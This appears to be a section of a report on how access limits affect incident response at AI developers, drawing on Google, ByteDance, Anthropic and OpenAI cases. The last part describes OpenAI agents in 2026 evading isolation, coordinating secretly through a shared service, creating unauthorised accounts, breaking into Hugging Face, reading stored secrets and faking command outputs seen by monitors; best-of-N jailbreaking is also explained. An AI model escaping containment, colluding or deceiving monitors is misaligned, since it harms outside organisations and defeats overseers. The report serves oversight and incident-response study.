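DORA agrees that nobody should control a whole process alone. It recommends review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated checks that block dangerous changes. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest group. RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code could fit this recommendation if both people belong to the on-call team. RAND's requirement that security staff approve sensitive actions in advance is closer to approval by the outside board.

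### Replacing direct access with reviewed tools

Google's experience, by contrast, suggests that limits on direct access can prevent enough outages to outweigh their drawbacks. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes how Google changed the way its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, work on live systems. Under the new rule, every change must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited emergency route.

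Zero Touch Prod is meant to prevent accidents such as an engineer typing the name of a busy cluster when she means to shut down an empty one, or a hastily written script deleting data on every machine instead of a few. Its software can block the shutdown of a service that still has user traffic, and it limits how many machines a change can affect at once. To run a sensitive command, the engineer uses a proxy, a program that stands between her and the service. The proxy has an approval service notify colleagues, waits until one of them approves, runs the command and records who did what and why.

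Google engineers estimated the benefit of Zero Touch Prod by setting criteria for which outages were relevant, applying them to a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of past outages) and extrapolating. They concluded that it could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. The estimated savings were well above the cost of adopting it.

This is a judgment about what would have happened, made by engineers at the company that built the tools. Czapiński and Wolafka don't give the sample size or the share of outages that the tools would have prevented outright. They also don't count incidents in which a proxy or a missing approver slowed the repair, which a fair comparison would need. As a rough calculation, suppose the tools prevent 13 of every 100 outages entirely, and all outages are equally long. The saving disappears if the other 87 last 15% longer, which is 18 minutes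 for a two-hour outage. If the tools only shorten some of the 13, a smaller delay would cancel the saving.

They also use a simple calculation to explain why Google wanted limits. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance that at least one of n engineers causes one is 1 − 0.999^n. That gives 1.4% for a team of 14 and 75% for 100 such teams together. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks negligible for each team can become serious for a company.

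Google assumed that a healthy on-call team needs 14 people to keep two on duty at a time. RAND's cap of 50 people working directly with the weights would allow three such teams, leaving eight places for everyone else, including the researchers. With tools like Google's, people outside that group could do more of the on-call work.

Google's *AI in SRE* describes a further step, in which AI agents repair live systems within safety limits. An agent may reduce the need for human access during an incident, but the company then has to control what the agent can access.

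### Automatic recovery in training clusters

Training clusters fail so often that developers have had to automate much of the response. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days during the training of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, on up to 16,384 GPUs (the processors used for AI training). That is about one every three hours. If an engineer had to request access and wait for a manager's approval before every restart, the cluster would sit idle much of the time.

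*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of how such automation works. It reports incident counts from 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 72% of the incidents were explicit failures, which produce an error message or another clear sign. About 11% were implicit failures, such as a job that hangs without reporting anything. The remaining 17% were restarts that staff ordered to change code or data.

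ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, tries cheap remedies before expensive ones:

1. It checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds, and removes a machine that is clearly faulty.
2. If the cause is unclear, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests.
3. If the tests find nothing, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts the job.
4. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes.
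5. If that also fails, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines. A machine that belongs to every group that fails is the likely culprit.

Across 19 very large jobs, removing machines after the routine checks resolved 33% of failures, restarting resolved 23%, and reverting code changes resolved 9%. Only 1% needed the reruns. About a third of failures are unaccounted for, and some of these were presumably hangs and slowdowns that ByteRobust handles separately.

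For those, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each training process, which lists the functions the process is currently running. Most healthy machines should show the same trace, so ByteRobust looks for machines whose traces differ and removes the whole group they belong to. A group may contain eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts removing the healthy ones because thousands of other GPUs would otherwise stand idle while someone found the exact machine.

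The time from locating a fault to restarting the job shows where this works well. In two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs, the averages were:

| Symptom | Mean time to restart |
|---|---|
| GPU unavailable | 10 seconds |
| Network error | 60 seconds |
| Error in the GPU software | 93 seconds |
| Operating system crash | 109 seconds |
| Invalid numbers in the training calculations | 71 minutes |

The three-month job spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. ByteDance measured its own system and compared it with a slower method of stress-testing machines, so the study supports automation but doesn't compare engineers with different levels of access. A company with less spare hardware or fewer engineers to build such tools might get worse results.

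Manual recovery did do worse on a much smaller cluster. Lablup, whose software manages the cluster, studied 504 GPUs in late 2025 and found that automatic retries succeeded in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. But the 33% comes from only 12 series of retries, 4 of which succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Operators may also have taken over the harder failures, which would make manual recovery look worse than it is.

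With this kind of automation, people need to log in less often, but the software needs broad permissions. ByteRobust runs an agent alongside every job that can stop processes, collect traces and restore checkpoints. It also keeps backup checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster to make restarts faster, which puts parts of the weights in more places. A developer that is cutting back software accounts, as Anthropic says it has done, would have to decide whether an agent like this is worth the risk.

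### Faults that still need an expert

Automation does worst when a fault leaves no clear sign or when a symptom can have several causes. In one month, ByteDance's larger jobs had 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't. Faulty infrastructure caused 21 of them and the researchers' own code caused 41. An engineer who can inspect the machines but not the code would be unable to examine what caused most of these errors.

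Silent data corruption is even harder to diagnose because a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. One bad result can spread to the whole run. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines.

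Slow diagnosis doesn't always mean a long interruption, because training can sometimes restart before engineers find the fault. When one job at ByteDance hung while testing the model, ByteRobust removed six suspect machines, brought in spares and restarted training. Engineers needed several more days of tests to discover that two of the six had defective GPUs. An access rule that delayed those engineers by an hour would not have affected the run. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing another hang by hand, and in a case like that, an hour's wait for access could add an hour to the interruption.

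These remaining cases will probably account for a growing share of downtime. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that frequent in-memory checkpoints make runs quicker to restore, so diagnosis becomes the bottleneck. The job cannot resume until someone or something has identified what to remove and which checkpoint is clean. A 30-minute wait for permission to investigate lengthens the interruption by at most a quarter if restoring the run takes two hours, but it can account for most of the downtime if restoring takes two minutes.

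Some diagnoses also need people from several organisations. Five were involved in the cluster that Lablup studied, including a telecommunications company, a model developer, NVIDIA and a storage supplier, and all of them could see the same monitoring data. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Lablup believes that no single team could have isolated it. This is one case, reported by a participant, but it illustrates how keeping suppliers away from a developer's monitoring data could make some faults harder to diagnose.

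Hardware repairs also bring in suppliers. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many of the failures needed vendor repair. If a cluster of 1,000 machines loses 20 to 50 a month, and security checks delay the vendor's repair of each one by a week, about 5 to 12 more machines will be out of service at any time. A developer can keep training despite the delay by buying that many extra spares.

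## Finding faults without reading user data

A stalled training job leaves its evidence in the developer's own logs, but when a finished model starts to answer badly, much of the evidence is in users' conversations, which engineers may not read freely. Anthropic has said that this kind of limit made it harder to investigate why several of its Claude models gave worse answers than usual in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the causes and why they took weeks to find.

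### Three overlapping faults

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the ones it always receives, and it opened an investigation only in late August, after they had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers then found three separate bugs in the software that serves the models:

| Fault | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | 4 September (main fix) |
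| Output corruption | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent a few short Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and users got worse answers. Anthropic had configured those servers for a coming feature that would let the model take inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load unintentionally sent many more short requests to the same servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

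When a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, but the rollout to every platform took another two weeks.

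The output corruption fault affected how the model chooses its words. A model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates the probability of every possible token and draws one at random, mostly from the likely ones. A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, a type of AI chip made by Google, occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

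The token selection fault was in the same step but was much harder to diagnose. Before drawing a token, the software discards the very unlikely ones, which means sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and may make small errors among the least likely. The fault developed over nine months:

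1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when users had turned randomness off. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token disappeared.
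3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the shortcut itself. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 first, then for Opus 3 eight days later, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which they found was now fast enough to use.

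Anthropic's tests had missed these faults. Before a release, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys the new version to a small group of servers first. But Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark can record a correct final answer despite the fault. The evaluations were also noisy, and the complaints were contradictory because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

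### How many days the privacy rules added

Anthropic says its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not examine the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The company lists this as one cause of the delay but describes its reliance on noisy evaluations as more fundamental. It does not say how many days the controls added.

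If the investigation began no earlier than 25 August, at least 20 of the routing fault's 30 days had passed before anyone was formally looking for it. The privacy rules could therefore have delayed the diagnosis by at most ten days, and may not have delayed it at all. The published dates do not allow a narrower estimate.

Wider access might also have helped engineers notice the fault sooner, but probably not in early August. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers have a visible flaw, and that misrouting spoils one in ten of the answers it affects. Both figures are illustrative. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of flawed answers rises from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers would need to check about this many answers from before the change and as many from after it:

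7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

That comes to about 1.2 million answers each time. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about 3,300 answers would have been enough.

Engineers would do better to start from a complaint than from a random sample. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server got poor answers throughout the conversation. An engineer who could read that conversation and see which server had produced the answers might have suspected the routing within hours. The privacy rules probably mattered most here, because many people complained publicly without sending Anthropic the conversation.

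With hindsight, though, engineers could have found each fault without reading anyone's messages. The length of a request and the type of server that handled it are enough to reveal misrouting. A program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions and report only the total. Even a copy of a bad conversation might not have helped much with the token selection fault, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on their debugging tools. They eventually gave the compiler's developers a short test program that produced correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs.

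Part of the delay may have been unrelated to access or testing. According to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, until 02:00 UTC on 28 August, because of a software rollout that Anthropic then undid. The dates match those of the output corruption fault. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for five days after Opus 4.1 had stopped. Checking which other models had received the change might have prevented that.

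The remedies Anthropic announced do not give engineers wider access to conversations:

- It developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken software.
- It planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.
- It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.
- It promised better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy.

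Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the "thumbs down" button in its apps. Such feedback is a form of access by consent. In its status notice for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had already helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

### A similar delay with a different cause

Users complained about Claude Code again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and does not mention privacy controls.

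Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Users disliked the result, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Anthropic had announced the change inside the program, so nobody needed to read a private conversation to find the cause, but the reversal still took 34 days.

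The second was a bug that Anthropic released on 26 March and fixed on 10 April. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program discarded the reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

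Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of that bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff use Claude Code themselves, but an experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

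The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction, four days after adding it.

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact version that customers have and by testing every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly. It also asked its newer model, Opus 4.7, to review the faulty code along with all the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug in the session-resuming feature, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. An expert or a capable model could therefore have found this fault from the source code alone.

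The 2026 case still offers some support for wider access. Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems. An engineer with full access would not have had to wait for those examples, but would still have had to work out why a session failed for the customer and ran properly on the engineer's own machine.

By a rough estimate, most of the delay would have remained in both years even with full access. If full access had halved the time spent on diagnosis, it would have saved at most 5 of the 30 days for the routing fault. For the bug in resumed sessions, it would have saved 4 of 15 days, if "over a week" means eight days. The halving is an assumption, and the two incidents are not a controlled comparison, because they involved different software and Anthropic may have had similar privacy rules in both.

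Some services prevent the developer's staff from reading conversations at all. Under zero data retention, the provider processes each prompt and answer and then discards them, so an engineer who investigates a day later has no conversations to read. OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its technology processes them, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Engineers on such a service could still use their own test prompts and any technical measurements the design makes available. The 2025 faults suggest that these would be enough to find misrouted requests or a compiler bug. To catch stray Thai characters, the developer would need a program inside the protected environment to count them, or a user willing to send an example.

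### Why misuse investigators want stored conversations

An engineer can often write a test that triggers a bug, but someone investigating an attack can't do the same because only the attacker knows what the attack consists of. This is the safety argument for storing conversations, and it led Anthropic to end zero data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and answers, starting on 9 June, on every platform that offers these models. The first models covered are Fable 5, which is generally available to customers, and Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use.

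Some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of success, for example, 300 versions would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests couldn't detect the repetition. Stolen passwords are also hard to detect this way, because a thief's requests may look like ordinary work until someone compares them with the account's usual activity.

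Real attackers have spread their work out this way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case does not show how many such attacks would get past checks on single requests, and Anthropic gave no figure when it explained the policy.

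OpenAI also says, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but it promises to keep zero retention for eligible customers. So the two companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the data and who may read it.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after software has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic also says it will use the data only for safety. An engineer investigating poor answers like those of 2025 presumably could not use these conversations, even though they might include the examples she needs.

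### The case against keeping them

These restrictions were not enough for many customers. Forrester noted that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

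Some of these objections are legal and would apply no matter how carefully Anthropic's reviewers behaved. A firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts. Rules on privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports can limit who may read them, and an Anthropic reviewer is unlikely to qualify.

Stored data can also reach people whom neither party intended. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that an attacker can steal it and a court can demand it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The article adds that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years and has not published its criteria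 for flagging.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

### Moving the data to the customer

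Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes a compromise designed with more than 100 customers. The system keeps 30 days of conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans the conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends its findings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

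The company released an early version in late November. Help Net Security reports that the software creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, which the customer's security team can retrieve and investigate. Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. Metz adds that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot access the related data.

OpenAI's planned system, Private Safety Processing, is similar. Its software would scan data stored on the customer's servers, or encrypted on OpenAI's, and would send OpenAI only a label for the type of activity. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* cautions that software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, so a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean the company's systems can't. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of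 its design.

Anthropic's transitional arrangement is hard to reconcile with its August statement. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to their own internal business applications and says that real-time checks still apply to all traffic. These conditions probably keep out most malicious strangers, but they do less to prevent misuse of stolen credentials, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for keeping the data. Anthropic either judged these customers a low risk for a few months or decided that losing them was the greater risk.

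It is also unclear how much stored data investigators need. Help Net Security's earlier article on the design, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, observes that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days. The company also hasn't said how many days of traffic the software examines together. If it examines one week at a time, an attacker who sends one part of an attack every ten days may escape notice even though all the data is still stored.

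Dividing the data by customer could have a similar effect. An attacker who uses stolen accounts at three companies leaves a third of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic may see three alerts, but it cannot compare the conversations behind them to tell whether they belong to one campaign. The June policy would have let approved reviewers make that comparison for data Anthropic held itself.

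To reduce the need for human readers, Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. But the company says a person who checks alerts still adds value by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Under the new design, that person works for the customer, so if an alert arrives when the customer has nobody on call, Anthropic knows that something may be wrong but cannot check.

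## Escalation and authority in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI staff saw evidence of a serious problem weeks before the people who led the response understood it. During training and internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated account of its response. Readers can use the dates to examine whether each delay came from a lack of permission, information or authority.

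### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message exchange, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
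| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the shared service failed under the agents' activity | Responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
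| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |

OpenAI made the link 23 days after the alert of 27 June and about 55 days after the internal team's observation, for which it gives only a rough date.

There was less time to prevent the break-in, which began on 11 July, about 46 days after the observation, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after responders opened the security incident. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents' own records support that date, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face had therefore ended the attack on its systems six days before the alert that led OpenAI to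 its own agents.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that carried it out came from evaluations that started on 7 July or later. The observation in May was perhaps the better opportunity to prevent it. OpenAI was still training the model that drove the attack while the message exchange and the route to the internet were open, and it later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication increased during that training. If someone had recognised the problem then, OpenAI could have changed the training as well as the test environment.

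In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that they "should" have done so, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

### What the responders lacked

The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May evidently had permission to see them. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether it told anyone. Either the team did not realise how serious the activity was, or its warning did not reach the people who could act on it.

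Responders to the June alert had enough access to trace the activity to a particular evaluation. They recognised that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised" that stopping the run was not required, but it is unclear whether they could make that decision themselves or were advising someone who could. OpenAI reports no case of a responder who wanted to stop the run but lacked the authority, so it is more likely that the run continued because they misjudged the danger.

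Missing permissions could still have affected the June response. Agents created unauthorised administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, but OpenAI reports no discovery of such an account before 5 July. If the June responders lacked permission to view the service's list of accounts, that restriction kept the most alarming evidence from them for eight days. Alternatively, they may have had access to the list and not checked it.

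On 5 July, responders clearly had enough permission and authority to act. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time that the message board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. The on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier.

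The leaders therefore treated the incident as a compromised service. Their staff fixed the weakness they knew about, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then approved a restart without understanding what the agents had been doing. The first new runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

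For the next 11 days, OpenAI had no alert to act on. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, but did not run them on these evaluations. The link to Hugging Face emerged only when the two companies compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, when OpenAI first made contact, a fuller exchange might have revealed the link three days sooner. Giving either company's staff more access to their own systems would not have helped them find the link sooner.

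The response on 19 July is the only interval that could have been spent mostly waiting for permission. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI does not say how much of this time went on reaching people, getting permission or working out what the alert meant. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at a weekend. Specialists may have been hard to reach, although OpenAI does not say where its on-call staff were.

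### Whether wider access would have helped

Even if responders spent all of those five and a half hours waiting for permission, that was only about 1% of the 23 days between the June alert and the link to Hugging Face. But faster permission could still have prevented some of the damage. By 14:43, agents had read 956 of the passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI kept in a cloud service, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

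The longer delays in the incident count against the claim that wider access speeds response. Staff with access had already noticed the problem, but what they knew did not reach leaders in a form that made the danger clear. With wider access, more people could have noticed it, but they would have had to escalate it through the same route.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its leaders could read the research teams' records. If the company had compartmentalised its research, that might explain why the warning from May did not reach them. But permission to read the records would not have been enough for the leaders to recognise the danger themselves. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined often ran to many millions of tokens each. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 100 hours to read 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. The leaders needed a short explanation from someone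 who already understood the activity.

OpenAI does not blame access limits for any of the delays. This is some evidence that the limits were not the main cause, especially since engineers had been unable to reach the systems they had to repair during the company's December 2024 outage. However, OpenAI was reducing standing privileges when it wrote the report, so it had little reason to dwell on any delay that such limits had caused. A critic in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

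### The new escalation rules

OpenAI has since introduced a procedure that leaves less to the judgement of whoever is on call:

1. Monitors read the reasoning and actions of models that can use tools, looking for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI requires this for reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.
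2. When a monitor finds something concerning, software notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour.
4. The responders who receive the page may end the experiment.
5. The 30-minute rule described earlier then applies, and they should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. The clock starts when they receive the page.

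OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time. This would make it less dangerous to have too few people on call, because the run would no longer continue while the company tried to reach someone.

The pause rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. The on-call staff had investigated and confirmed that the activity was real, but they did not think it required stopping the run. Under the new rule, they could have kept the run going only by showing that the alert was false. OpenAI is still developing the criteria for severity, which will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

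On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 if the page had gone out immediately, or by 13:03 if it had taken 30 minutes. Either pause would have come well before the agents had read the 956 secrets. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alert on 19 July came from a conventional security tool. The responders also had to work out what to pause, because the alert concerned account activity and they only later connected it with the evaluation.

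OpenAI is building a tool to solve that last problem. It would let responders halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent, across the company. A responder could use such a tool without permission to read the weights or log in to the machines, so OpenAI could give it to many more people than it could safely let into the systems.

OpenAI also promises that its revised plan will set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart, and which teams must take part in the response. Restart approval matters particularly here because the attack began after evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not published which roles will make these decisions, so the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in published safety frameworks remains.

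### How much earlier the alarm might have come

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers happened early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, at least nine days before the alert that started the investigation.

This is OpenAI's own estimate, based on records of the incident rather than a repeat of it. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so they should do well on the same records but may do worse when agents misbehave differently.

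The estimate also does not include false alarms. The evaluations that began in July involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in a thousand. Responders would receive 20 false alerts and spend ten hours on them if each took the full 30 minutes to disprove. After dismissing that many false alarms, they may not check the next alert carefully.

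Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors read. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected what its monitors ultimately saw. Wijk and colleagues found false command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The cases they noticed were small, obvious tests. Both groups found that the agents reasoned openly about tampering, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have a good chance of catching it. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to maintain monitoring that does not depend on the agents' transcripts.

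### Valid alerts that reviewers dismiss

The pause rule depends on responders correctly judging whether an alert is false. Anthropic has found that its reviewers sometimes got a similar judgement wrong. Its automated monitors flag flawed training environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises), such as those with impossible tasks or tasks that reward cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

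The reviewers were checking the quality of training tasks, not responding to live security alerts, so they faced no 30-minute deadline or active intruder. They had the access and authority to intervene, but they still did not act on a valid warning.

Workload may be part of the explanation. A person had to rule on every flagged environment, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it froze changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once someone had fixed them. Anthropic has not said how many valid flags its reviewers had dismissed, so their error rate can't be calculated.

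Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's written rule is strict, requiring responders to determine "conclusively" that an alert is false, but a tired responder can still reach that conclusion too easily. A company could guard against this by having someone from another team recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

Anthropic has gone beyond a rule for responders by automating its response to escapes from test environments. When a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access, software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. If the software recognises the attempt, a delay in reaching that person no longer gives the model more time to continue.

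### Locking down the model

OpenAI also restricted access after the incident to contain it. By 23 July, it had shut down all known work with the family of research models that included the main attacker and had locked down those models' weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) with that attacker and with models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

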